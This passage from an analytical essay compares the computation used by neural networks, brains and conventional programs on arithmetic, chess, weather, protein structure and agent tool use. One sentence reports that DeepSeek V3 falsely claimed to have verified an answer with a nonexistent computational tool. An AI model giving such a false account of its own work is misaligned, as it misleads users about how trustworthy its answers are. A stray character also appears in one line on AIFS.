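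Cannell answered that such step-by-step methods use more energy than they seem to, because fetching data from distant memory takes a lot of energy. He may be right about many tasks, but multiplication is a counterexample. Engineers may also have missed some of the methods that evolution missed, because they designed transformers for chips that do many operations at once.

The two searches also may not have been very independent. The inventors of neural networks took the idea from the brain, and the commenter with the sine example wondered whether they would have thought of it otherwise. Cannell replied that researchers had tried many other approaches, which had lost. That makes borrowing a less complete explanation.

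Even perfect agreement between brains and networks would show little about how much computation each needs. A hardware multiplier, a champion mental calculator and the successful network that Bai and colleagues examined all add up products of single digits column by column, but the number of operations they use differs by many orders of magnitude. The multiplier takes one operation, the champion takes about 10^16 by the central estimate, and the network takes around 10^9 even for four-digit factors, on the earlier assumptions about its size. Agreement also doesn't prove that a method is the best, since nearly everyone used some version of the school method before Karatsuba found a faster one.

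### Exceptional people with ordinary brains

One commenter called geniuses such as the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan a "super-strong case" for the existence of algorithms that evolution did not produce. Their brains had the same basic design as everyone else's and used about as much energy, so the commenter concluded that they must have been running better algorithms. Another wrote that von Neumann showed that a human brain could be orders of magnitude more productive. Cannell disagreed. He thought von Neumann showed only that a brain can learn reasonably efficient circuits for numbers, even though evolution never selected for this.

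Multiplication is one of the few mental tasks where this improvement is easy to measure. The record holder is about 20 times as fast as an ordinary adult with pencil and paper, so if we count everything the brain computes, practice and better methods cut the total computation by the same factor. Software alone can therefore produce a real reduction, but this one closes only about one of the seventeen orders of magnitude between a person and a calculator.

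Ramanujan's work is harder to interpret. Most mathematicians would never have found his theorems, however long they tried, so there is no ordinary amount of computation to compare with his. Some of his talent may also have come from physical differences in his brain. Both men are among the most extreme cases out of billions of people. They show that the usual human methods are not the best a brain can run, but they don't show that there are methods that need a million times less computation.

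### Whether the gap limits neural networks

There are several problems with the opposite argument, that the arithmetic gap suggests neural networks are inherently wasteful and that this will limit how capable they can become.

The amount of computation needed for the example multiplication varies by ten orders of magnitude from one neural network to another. Most of the waste comes from using a very large, general model on a narrow task and making it write out many small steps.

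The argument would also apply to people, who by the central estimate use even more computation than the language model to multiply two numbers. People still developed mathematics and built calculators. Systems that are bad at arithmetic can also use tools that are good at it.

At ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, the 400 joules that the language model uses for one multiplication cost about a thousandth of a cent, so the waste matters only when a task needs many exact steps. A simulation with a billion multiplications would take about 110 megawatt-hours if a language model wrote out each one, and some of the answers would be wrong. A processor would use about 0.005 joules on the same arithmetic. The gap is a good reason not to run such a simulation inside a language model, but it is not evidence of a limit on what networks can do in other kinds of work.

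### Existence proofs, lower bounds and ceilings

The room for improvement on a task is the computation it takes now divided by the least computation that could do it. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three kinds of claim about this ratio. An existence proof shows that it is large for at least one task, a lower bound shows that it is at least a certain size, and an upper bound shows that it is at most a certain size.

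The word "bound" adds to the confusion here because a proven lower bound on the number of steps a task needs is also an upper limit on how many steps anyone can save.

| Claim | What the gap shows about multiplication | What it shows about general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | A far cheaper method exists | At least one task has a far cheaper method |
| Lower bound on gains | At least 4 × 10^14 for the language model in the example | Close to 1, if arithmetic is a small share of the work |
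| Ceiling on gains | None in gates or energy | None |

The arithmetic gap shows that at least one task a general-purpose AI performs can be done with far less computation. This also gives a lower bound on how much more efficient the whole system could become, but the bound is usually tiny. If multiplication takes 1% of a system's computation, eliminating that 1% improves overall efficiency by a factor of only about 1.01. It makes almost no difference whether the better method uses a thousand or a trillion times less computation, because the other 99% of the work stays the same.

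The arithmetic gap does not set an upper limit on AI efficiency. Nobody knows the minimum computation needed even for multiplication, and nobody has defined tasks such as writing a good letter precisely enough to begin working out a minimum. Setting an upper limit requires a different kind of evidence, such as the physical limits behind Cannell's energy calculations.

### How far one example should move an estimate

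Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a single example should change someone's beliefs. Suppose that on a wide view, 60% of cognitive tasks have an algorithm that needs at least a million times less computation than the one brains and networks use, while on a narrow view only 5% do. Suppose also that someone initially gives the wide view a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. These numbers are all made up for illustration.

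If this person picks one task at random and it turns out to have an algorithm that needs little computation, that is strong evidence for the wide view. The result is 12 times as likely under the wide view as under the narrow view (60% against 5%). The odds in favor of the wide view therefore rise from 1:4 to 12:4, and the chance that it is right rises from 20% to 75%.

But people chose arithmetic by searching for tasks that suited machines, and it was one of the best they found. The relevant probability is therefore the chance that such a search finds at least one task with an algorithm that needs little computation. If the search covers ten independent tasks, that chance is 1 − 0.4^10, or nearly 100%, on the wide view and 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, on the narrow view.

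| Tasks in the search | Chance of at least one success, wide view | Chance of at least one success, narrow view | Updated chance that the wide view is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 40% | 38% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 99.4% | 20% |

People have tried to use computers for far more than 100 tasks, so the last row is the most realistic. Under both views, we should expect to find at least one task like multiplication, so learning about one barely changes the estimate.

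The same reasoning applies to the evidence on Cannell's side. If people remove every task with a known efficient algorithm from the list of AI problems, none of the remaining tasks will have one, whichever view is correct, so finding none should not change the estimate.

A list of tasks fixed in advance would be much more informative. Suppose it had 20 tasks, and computer scientists later found efficient algorithms for two of them. If they always found an efficient algorithm when one existed, that result would be about 40,000 times as likely under the narrow view as under the wide view. If they found only half of those that existed, the ratio would be less than three.

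## Tasks where conventional programs beat neural networks, and tasks where they lose

Nobody has drawn up such a list, but for a few tasks there are published figures for the computation used by both a conventional program and a neural network of similar quality. These are well-known tasks, not a random sample, so they are open to the same selection objection as multiplication, but they show how much the gap varies.

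### Chess and the insect brain

In a 2018 interview, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that playing chess much better than a human takes "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain". He thought that science makes better use of human brains than chess does, but that nobody knew how much better. Byrnes quotes the remark in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* and suggests it was based on a comparison of size. A network that plays superhuman chess can have fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses.

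The comparison changes if we use computing rates instead of sizes. With Carlsmith's assumptions about spikes and FLOP, the bee's billion synapses come to between 10^8 and 10^11 FLOP/s. AlphaZero, the chess-playing network that DeepMind announced in 2017, ran at about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s in its best-known match. That is at least two thousand times the bee's rate.

Conventional programs fit the remark better. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a forum post from August 2020, estimates that the free chess program Stockfish, running on a 1994 desktop computer with a 100 MHz 486 processor, would match Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The 486 completes at most one instruction per clock cycle, or 10^8 per second at that speed, which is the bottom of the bee's range. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, puts Stockfish 8 at about 3,000 on Elo, the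 usual chess rating scale, when it runs on the equivalent of a 300 MHz Pentium II. No human has reached 2,900. Both figures are extrapolations from newer computers, but if they are roughly right, Christiano's remark holds for a program that contains no neural network.

### AlphaZero against a hand-written program

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and has to judge the positions it reaches. Stockfish originally judged them with a formula written by people. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the formula as a weighted sum of features such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. The formula was accurate only in quiet positions, so Stockfish played out any pending captures before applying it. Stockfish also used alpha-beta pruning, which skips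 every line of play that the program can prove would not affect the result.

AlphaZero instead used a network that learned entirely from games against itself. The network estimated who was winning and gave each possible move a probability, and the search concentrated on the moves the network rated highly.

AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish 8, winning 155 and losing six (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *AlphaZero*, 2018). Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, and AlphaZero ran on 44 cores plus four first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million.

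AlphaZero therefore needed only a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, but each position took far more work. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters, according to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). It applies nearly all of them at each of the 64 squares, so one position takes about 2 × 27.6 million × 64 = 3.5 × 10^9 FLOP. Stockfish's cores, running at about 3 GHz, had some 2,200 clock cycles per position, enough for perhaps 2,000 to 4,000 instructions.

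| Program in the 2018 match | Operations per position | Positions per second | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 2,000–4,000 | 60 million | 1–2 × 10^11 |
| AlphaZero | 3.5 × 10^9 | 60,000 | 2 × 10^14 |

AlphaZero performed roughly a thousand times as many operations as Stockfish, but it was also the stronger player. To compare the computation each needs at equal strength, we can use games DeepMind ran in which AlphaZero had less time. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, AlphaZero was still dominant with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and Stockfish pulled ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth. So at equal strength, the neural network used somewhere between 30 and 150 times as many operations as the hand-written program.

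The order reverses when the programs are compared by energy use. Each TPU was rated at 75 watts, and 44 server cores at around 300 watts in total, so AlphaZero's machine drew perhaps twice as much power as Stockfish's. With a tenth to a thirtieth of the time, AlphaZero would have needed a fifth to a fifteenth of the energy. TPUs do vast numbers of simple 8-bit operations using very little energy, while Stockfish's instructions were more complex and harder to run in bulk.

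Training takes additional computation. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate the practice games, and learning chess took about nine hours. The chips' peak speed is 92 trillion operations per second, so generating the games took at most 1.5 × 10^22 operations. Stockfish's formula took years of human work and automated testing, which nobody has counted in FLOP.

### A small network inside a conventional program

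In August 2020 the Stockfish developers added a neural network to their chess program. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of about 90 Elo in 100,000 test games. The rest of the program, including alpha-beta pruning, stayed hand-written.

The network was designed to run fast on ordinary processors. Its first layer had 10.5 million weights and the remaining layers only about 17,500. The first layer's inputs described which piece stood on which square, and a typical move changed just a few of them, so the program could update the layer's previous sums with about a thousand additions. The later layers took another 35,000 operations, so evaluating a position took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation AlphaZero needed. According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, switching to the network halved Stockfish's speed from 100 million positions per second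 to 50 million. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, evaluated 40,000 per second.

*Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE* (Pohl, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison because both versions of Stockfish 16 had the same hardware and time limits. One version used the neural network and the other used the older hand-written formula. On one processor thread, with three minutes per game plus one second per move, the network version rated 295 points higher. Chess programmers often estimate that doubling the thinking time adds 50 to 70 points. By that estimate, the network improved play about as much as multiplying the thinking time by roughly 20 to 60.

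A reply to Pohl objects that the developers had tuned the search to suit the network, which put the formula at a disadvantage. Another commenter points out that the last Stockfish release without a network scored 3,470 on the same list, close to the 3,484 of Stockfish 16 with the formula. The tuning therefore explains little of the difference between the network and the formula, although three more years of work on a search suited to the formula might have raised its score.

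For a while Stockfish used both the formula and the network. SPEC's description of the processor benchmark *706.stockfish_r* covers a version that used the formula when one side was clearly winning and the network when the game was close. The Stockfish developers then removed the formula completely in version 16.1. Version 18 can search over 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware, and the Stockfish team describes it as stronger than any human even on old or low-end machines. For version 19, the team trained Stockfish's small, fast network to imitate a large, slow Leela network, using hundreds of billions of positions that the Leela network had scored.

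*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. The best approach in chess is therefore Stockfish's mixture of a search that people wrote and an evaluation learned from data.

### Chess without any search

Ruoss and colleagues tested whether a network could play chess without searching ahead. They had the chess program Stockfish 16 score 15 billion moves, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor thread, and trained transformers to predict the scores. The largest, with 270 million parameters, rates every legal move and plays the best one. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2,299 against other programs. Because the opponents were different, the two ratings may not be directly comparable.

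Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, reached the same strength with much less computation by giving their network a better way to represent how squares relate to each other. For example, a distant square on a bishop's diagonal matters more to it than a neighbouring square of the other colour. They count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, so the table shows double their counts to match the FLOP used so far.

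| Network, no search | Elo | FLOP per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 8.5 × 10^11 |
| Monroe and Chalmers, 243 million parameters | 2,347 | 2.6 × 10^10 |
| Monroe and Chalmers, 6 million parameters | 2,105 | 4 × 10^8 |

Most of the 33-fold reduction in computation between the first two rows comes from running the network fewer times. The first network has to run about 20 times to choose a move, once for each legal move, while the second runs only once.

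Search still plays stronger chess with less computation. With 1.5 seconds per position, Stockfish 16 had a rating of 2,940 against other programs, 641 points more than the 270-million-parameter transformer. That time is 4.5 × 10^9 clock cycles on one 3 GHz core. Even if the core did 64 of the small integer operations in Stockfish's network every cycle, the total would be about a third of the transformer's.

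The network evaluates some positions much more accurately than Stockfish does. In one tournament game, Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the opponent can't break through. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still rated its own side at +7, although a rating of +3 normally means a win more than 99% of the time. Monroe and Chalmers's larger network rated the position as a probable draw in one run, and the game was drawn. They chose the example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

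*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a similar Leela network, which won all five games against a player rated over 2,100 without searching. That player was well below grandmaster level, so the five wins are weak evidence of how good the network is.

General language models play chess much worse than any of these specialised networks. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words by April 2026. A model with 10^11 active parameters that wrote 2,000 tokens per move would use 4 × 10^14 FLOP, about 15,000 times as many as Monroe and Chalmers's larger network.

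### Weather

Conventional weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the laws of physics to calculate how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change from one time step to the next. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one with boxes about 9 kilometres wide and time steps of seven and a half minutes, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps.

Learned weather models take much longer time steps. GraphCast, which DeepMind published in 2023, was trained on 39 years of past weather and moves forward six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of ECMWF's main physics model on 90% of 1,380 measures, and each took under a minute on a single TPU v4. At peak speed, that chip does about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP in a minute, so a forecast needs at most that much computation. This upper limit is only about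 ten times what the general language model would use to multiply two numbers if it wrote as much working as GPT-5 does.

ECMWF began running its own learned system, AIFS, operationally in February 2025 and added a version that produces many alternative forecasts in July. ECMWF says this version makes forecasts more than ten times as fast as the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

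AIFS has a grid spacing of about 30 kilometres, compared with 9 kilometres for the physics model. Making the physics model as coarse as AIFS would reduce its computation by a factor of roughly 37, because it would have fewer boxes in both horizontal directions and could take longer time steps. But it would also be less accurate, whereas AIFS matches or beats the 9-kilometre model on many measures. The thousandfold figure is fair for those measures. AIFS產 has no equivalent forecast for local detail that only the finer grid shows, so the two can't be compared there.

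AIFS also can't replace the physics model completely. It starts from a description of the current weather, which ECMWF produces by combining observations with its physics model, and its historical training data came from a similar process. Training also takes computing. GraphCast trained for four weeks on 32 TPUs, the same chip time as making 1.3 million forecasts. If the thousandfold ratio applies to GraphCast, that is equivalent to about 1,300 physics forecasts, or two weeks' output for a centre making 50 forecasts twice a day.

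Networks are less reliable for weather unlike anything in their training data. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues trained a weather network after removing all the strongest tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5) from its data. The network then greatly underestimated the strength of category 5 storms. A physics model avoids this problem because it applies the same equations to storms of every strength.

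### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The conventional way to predict the shape from physics is molecular dynamics, which repeatedly calculates the forces on every atom and moves each atom a tiny distance. Each step covers about 2.5 femtoseconds, so simulating 100 microseconds takes about 4 × 10^10 steps.

In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research simulated the folding of 12 small proteins on Anton, a supercomputer they had built for such simulations. Most of the proteins folded into shapes close to those found by experiment. Anton had 512 custom chips and could simulate about 16 microseconds per day, so 100 microseconds took about six days. The largest protein had only 80 amino acids, and the researchers chose all 12 because they fold unusually fast.

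DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (2021) predicts a protein's final shape directly. In its fastest published setting, it took about 36 seconds for a protein of 256 amino acids on one V100, a graphics chip from 2017. In the main international test of prediction methods, its typical error was about the width of an atom. Six days on Anton uses about seven million times as much chip-time as 36 seconds on the V100.

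That ratio is very rough. The chips are different, and the 36 seconds leave out a search through databases for related proteins, which often takes longer than running the network. The simulation also shows how the protein folds and moves, which AlphaFold 2 doesn't. But proteins of ordinary size can take a thousand times as long to fold as the ones Anton simulated, so the true ratio for finding the final shape is probably larger. AlphaFold's success also depended on well over 100,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over several decades.

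### Vision and language

No hand-written program recognises photographs or understands ordinary text nearly as well as a neural network, so we can't compare how much computing the two need for these tasks. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a neural network failed to name the object in a photograph within five guesses 15.3% of the time. The best rival failed 26.2% of the time, and even that program learned from examples, using features people had designed. In language, the Cyc project has employed people to write common-sense rules since 1984. It has millions of them, but no program built on them can discuss an ordinary page of text as well as a chatbot.

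Capable researchers looked for a short vision program for about fifty years without finding one. This is some evidence that none exists, since they would have had a reasonable chance of finding it. Their failure is much weaker evidence against a long program that runs quickly, because such a program could hold as much information as a network. A network with 10^8 weights of 16 bits each contains 200 megabytes, far more than a team of programmers could work out and type in. Most researchers stopped looking once networks had won, so the lack of a discovery since 2012 is very weak evidence. Nobody can prove that no such program exists, since there are no useful lower bounds on the computation needed even for multiplication.

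### Short descriptions and short running times

The description length of a task is the length of the shortest program that does it. It is very short for multiplication and probably long for tasks that need a lot of stored knowledge, such as recognising dogs. People can write a short program themselves, but they have to get a long one from data, as they do when they train a neural network.

Conventional programs handle programming languages better than human languages. A programming language has an exact grammar of a few dozen pages, and a conventional program can analyse a line of code in several thousand instructions. English has no complete written grammar, and the meaning of a sentence often depends on facts about the world.

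Chess, however, also has a short description. A program containing the rules and an instruction to try every possible line of play would fit on a couple of pages and play perfectly, but in practice it would never finish. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of chess positions at 10^47, so even at 500 million per second, visiting each one once would take about 6 × 10^30 years. Go has even simpler rules, but no scientist found a successful hand-written way to judge its positions, and programs became strong only when they learned to judge them from games.

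For a conventional program to win, the task's description must therefore be short and also take few steps to carry out. When it takes too many steps, a neural network can store regularities that let it skip most of them, as GraphCast does when it advances a weather forecast six hours in one step. The network is a longer program, but it runs faster. Stockfish replaced a human-readable formula with about 20 megabytes of weights and played much better chess on the same processor.

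| Task | Short exact description? | Quick to carry out? | Cheapest good method known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying, sorting | Yes | Yes | Written program |
| Chess | Yes | No | Written search with a small network |
| Go | Yes | No | Search guided by a network |
| Weather | Mostly | No | Network, with a physics model to start it |
| Protein structure | Mostly | No | Network |
| Photographs, ordinary language | None known | | Network |

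Sorting is another task that takes a conventional program far less computation than a language model. The program sorts a million numbers with about 20 million comparisons. A language model with 10^11 active parameters would have to read and write at least two million tokens, which would take at least 4 × 10^17 FLOP, or twenty billion times as many operations. Ordinary software has for decades handled most other tasks in the first row, such as encryption and finding the shortest route on a map.

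In the other rows, either there is no hand-written program, or it uses more computing than the neural network, or it is ahead by a factor of about a hundred on one measure and behind on another. If these tasks resemble the work people want from AI more than multiplication does, the factor of 10^14 is a very poor estimate of what hand-written algorithms could save.

But this pattern comes from a handful of famous cases, and it is easy to find a rule that fits so few. Finding the prime factors of a 600-digit number is an exception. The task has a short exact description, and every published method for ordinary computers is hopelessly slow, so under this pattern a neural network should do well at it. No network has found a shortcut, perhaps because the factors of large numbers have no regularities to learn.

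## How much is gained by passing arithmetic to a calculator

A general-purpose system such as a language model can leave multiplication to a processor, as people leave it to a calculator. It can then use its own network only for work that no conventional program does well.

### One multiplication by tool call

The model reads the question and a description of the tools it can use. It then writes a call, a short piece of text in a fixed format, such as `calculate(12345678 * 87654321)`. An ordinary program running alongside the model detects the call and has a processor multiply the numbers. The program adds the result to the text, which the model reads before answering the user.

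The model's claim to have used a tool is no substitute for that program. In sanand0's test, DeepSeek V3 claimed to have checked its work with a "reliable computational tool" that did not exist.

A general model with 10^11 active parameters uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a tool call for the example costs roughly this much:

| Step | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Read the question | 19 | 3.8 × 10^12 |
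| Write the call | 15 | 3 × 10^12 |
| Multiply on the processor | 0 | 1 |
| Read the result | 8 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| Write the answer | 8 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| Total | 50 | 10^13 |

The token counts assume three digits per token and a little formatting. The processor also has to run the software that interprets the call. Starting Python takes perhaps 10^8 instructions, but that is only a hundred-thousandth of the total computation.

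Calling a calculator takes a fortieth of the 4 × 10^14 FLOP that the model uses to work out the product itself in 2,000 tokens, and the answer is right as long as the model copies the digits correctly. But the tool call still takes 10^13 times as many operations as the calculator does. Nearly all of them are used to read and write text, about half of which is the factors and the product.

Dugan, Jimenez Beneto and colleagues avoid the written call by letting the network's internal signals control an exact arithmetic unit. In the example, the network would no longer have to write the call or read the result, which would leave about 27 tokens and save a little under half.

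Processing the tool descriptions can take more computation than everything else. A 200-token description would add 4 × 10^13 FLOP, although a company can process it once and store the results for later requests. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a guide to connecting models to outside software, gives an example in which tool descriptions take up 150,000 tokens. Letting the model look up only the descriptions it needs reduces this to 2,000. This 98.7% saving is illustrative rather than measured, and the example doesn't involve arithmetic.

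### One program for a billion products

Tool calls save far more when one program does many calculations. Suppose the model uses 200 tokens to read a request, write a short program and report the result. This takes 4 × 10^13 FLOP. If the program multiplies a billion pairs of numbers, the model uses 40,000 FLOP per product, ten billion times less than if it wrote out the working for each one.

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) explain this by comparing how the lengths of programs and written reasoning grow with the number of steps. A loop takes a few dozen tokens to write whether it runs ten times or ten million times, while written reasoning needs more tokens for every step. So whatever the limit on how much text a model can handle, some problems are large enough that only the program fits.

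The saving also depends on keeping the numbers outside the model. A program can read a billion pairs from a file, but if the model had to copy them into the call at six tokens per pair, the copying would take 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. For example, Anthropic recommends having a program filter a 10,000-row spreadsheet so that the model reads only five rows. Running model-written code also requires a secure environment and monitoring, which add overhead.

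### Why the size of the arithmetic gap hardly matters

Let f be the share of a workload's computation that programs can take over, and k the factor by which they reduce the cost of that share. If the whole workload originally costs 1, the part left for the model still costs 1 − f, and the part that moves to programs now costs f/k. The total gain is therefore

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967.

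| Share f | Gain with k = 10 | Gain with k = 1,000 | Gain with k = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999999 | 10 | 999 | 1,000,000 |

When f is 0.99, a k of 99 gives a gain of 50, and raising k to a trillion only doubles it. The gain can never exceed 1/(1 − f), because the model still has to do the rest of the work. To reduce a whole workload's computation by a factor of a million, programs would have to take over all but a millionth of the original computation.

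Even for a request to multiply two numbers, the gain falls far short of that. The model must still read the question, which takes 19 tokens, about 1% of the 2,000 in the written working, so a calculator can't reduce the computation for a single product by much more than a factor of 100. In ordinary use the gain is much smaller, because only about 3% of messages to ChatGPT ask for a calculation. If these use 3% of the computation, eliminating it would improve overall efficiency by a factor of 1.03.

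### How much reasoning code can replace

Calculation makes up a larger share of the work when models solve mathematics problems. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the sentences in models' written reasoning by purpose. Calculation and algebra accounted for 32.7% of sentences, recalling facts for 20.1% and planning for 15.5%. If sentences are equally long on average and code could do all the calculation with negligible computing, total computing would fall by a factor of about 1.5. Counting every sentence that checks or collects results as calculation too would raise that factor to at most 1.9.

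For some problems the share is much higher. In one of their examples, a model wrote more than 60 sentences to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, which a program can do in one line.

Measured savings are larger than the sentence counts suggest. In *SymCode* (2025), solutions written as code averaged 699 output tokens, compared with 2,991 for step-by-step reasoning in prose. Letting the models correct failed programs raised the average to 890, still less than a third of the prose figure. Part of the saving probably arises because code takes fewer words than prose to express the same plan.

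Code also helps with problems that don't look like calculation. Lin and Xu trained two versions of a model with eight billion parameters, only one of which could run Python, and gave each 256 attempts at 512 difficult competition problems. 15.4% of the problems were solved only by the version with Python, and 1.8% only by the version without it. The Python version was about 9% more successful even on the problems rated least suitable for an algorithm. These results show that code lets a model solve more problems, but they don't show how much computation it saves.

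### Where agents use their tokens

An agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, calling tools and reading the results. At each step it rereads the instructions and the conversation so far. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that on 500 coding problems, rereading this stored text was the largest cost in every phase, although writing a token costs about 80 times as much as rereading one. In *Tokenomics* (2026), agents based on GPT-5 used an average of 59.4% of their tokens to review code across 30 programming tasks.

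In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) broke down the cost of running Claude Code, a programming agent. Fixed instructions and tool descriptions accounted for about 75% of the cost, and hidden reasoning and costs they couldn't assign made up 19%. Text that a user's own software could shorten, such as test results and files, accounted for the other 6%. By the formula, deleting all of that text would reduce the total cost by a factor of only 1.06.

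Real savings can be even smaller, because the formula assumes the remaining work stays the same. The most aggressive tool in the study removed 38.4% of the text in tool results but raised the bill by 6.8%. Agents sometimes searched again or ran extra tests after losing information they needed.

These figures are shares of tokens or money, which can differ a lot from shares of FLOP. When a model rereads stored text, it skips most of the computation with the weights but still has to compare each new token with the earlier ones. In the earlier example with 80 layers, comparing each new token with 100,000 stored tokens takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP, more than the 2 × 10^11 FLOP for the weights. None of these studies measures how much of an agent's computation conventional code could do.

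### Turning repeated work into programs

The strongest objection to this calculation is that the share f is not fixed. Someone who does the same sums every week eventually makes a spreadsheet, and a better AI system might similarly turn much more of its own thinking into programs. Raising f from 0.9 to 0.99 would increase the maximum gain tenfold.

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple case in which a model writes a program once instead of answering each request directly. Some of the researchers work at the company XY.AI Labs. The requests required choosing a function and filling in its inputs. Writing the program took 9,600 tokens, and answering directly took 552 tokens per request, so the program saved tokens after about 17 requests. After 1,000 requests, it had used 57 times fewer tokens. The program completed 96% of the tasks.

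Reading 5,680 invoices, many of them poorly scanned, was much harder to automate. A program with fixed text-matching rules got 20.3% of the key fields right, while the model got 80.0%. A hybrid, in which code controlled the process and called the model to read the fields, was as accurate as the model alone. Its median time was less than half the model's, although retries raised its average to about ten seconds.

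*Agentic Compilation* (2026) makes a similar cost calculation for tasks on websites. An agent's model costs grow in proportion to the number of times it repeats a task, while a script needs the model only once, unless the website changes enough to break the script. *TraceCompiler* (2026), which turns records of agents' work into mostly fixed procedures, assumes the long-run saving without measuring it.

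The best evidence that f can grow comes from a system at Microsoft that deals with faults in cloud networks. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes how it converts an agent's successful steps into a hybrid procedure, in which the model only interprets or classifies information. If the hybrid keeps working, code replaces the model completely. At launch, essentially every run needed an agent. Eight months later, the runs divided like this:

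| Type of run | Tokens per run | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 10,000–50,000 | 25% |
| Hybrid | 1,000–5,000 | 30% |
| Code only | 0 | 45% |

The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. The midpoints of the token ranges give almost the same reduction, with the average falling 3.6-fold, from 30,000 tokens to 8,400. Nearly all the remaining tokens are used by the quarter of runs that still need an agent, so the reduction would be only fourfold even if hybrid runs used no tokens. These results come from one organisation without a control group, and cheaper models may explain part of the fall in cost.

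The gain is smaller for rare incidents. Malik's default rules require at least ten successful agent runs before a procedure becomes hybrid, and 50 successful hybrid runs before code takes over. At the midpoint token counts, these runs use 450,000 tokens for each type of incident. Token use falls by a factor of 67 for a type that occurs 1,000 times and by a factor of 4 for one that occurs 60 times, but it doesn't fall at all for one that occurs ten times. The code can also stop working when the environment changes. After a firmware update altered the format of one command's output, the code failed and the system temporarily went back to using the model.

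Counting lines of code makes it easy to overestimate f. *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026) describes a tool with about 4,300 lines of ordinary Python and only 230 that connect it to a language model. The model still rewrites the code, repairs failed attempts and describes the changes, so it probably accounts for most of the computation. For one type of file with a regular format, the developers could remove the model.

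A model can also write new functions, which the system in *LLM-as-Code* (2026) keeps as ordinary code once they pass tests. An agent built on this design scored 86.8 on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, in 15 steps. The strongest competitor scored 80.4 and could take up to 100 steps. Fewer steps don't necessarily mean less computation, and according to the paper, open-ended research may still need a model to direct it.

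### Algorithms discovered by AI

AI systems have also found new algorithms, which could increase f beyond routine work. In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev discovered sorting routines that were up to 70% faster for very short lists, but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Another of its programs made one operation in training the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. By the formula, that operation took about 5% of the training time, so even eliminating it would have saved no more than that.

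These discoveries improve conventional programs or the arithmetic inside networks, but none replaces a network's general reasoning with a program that needs far less computation. AlphaEvolve also depends on an automatic test for each candidate program. A computer can check whether a list is sorted and how long the sorting took, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether advice is good.

A neural network sometimes needs less computation than a conventional program, as in weather forecasting and judging chess positions. A system that kept looking for more efficient methods would therefore sometimes replace its programs with networks.

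## Estimates of how much more efficient AI could become

Several writers have estimated how much more efficient AI could become. They start from the computation a person needs to learn, the speed of the brain, the least energy that physics allows for a calculation, or how fast AI software has improved so far. None of them uses arithmetic as evidence. The estimates apply to different resources, so a reduction of five orders of magnitude in one may be unrelated to the same reduction in another.

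### Training compared with a human lifetime

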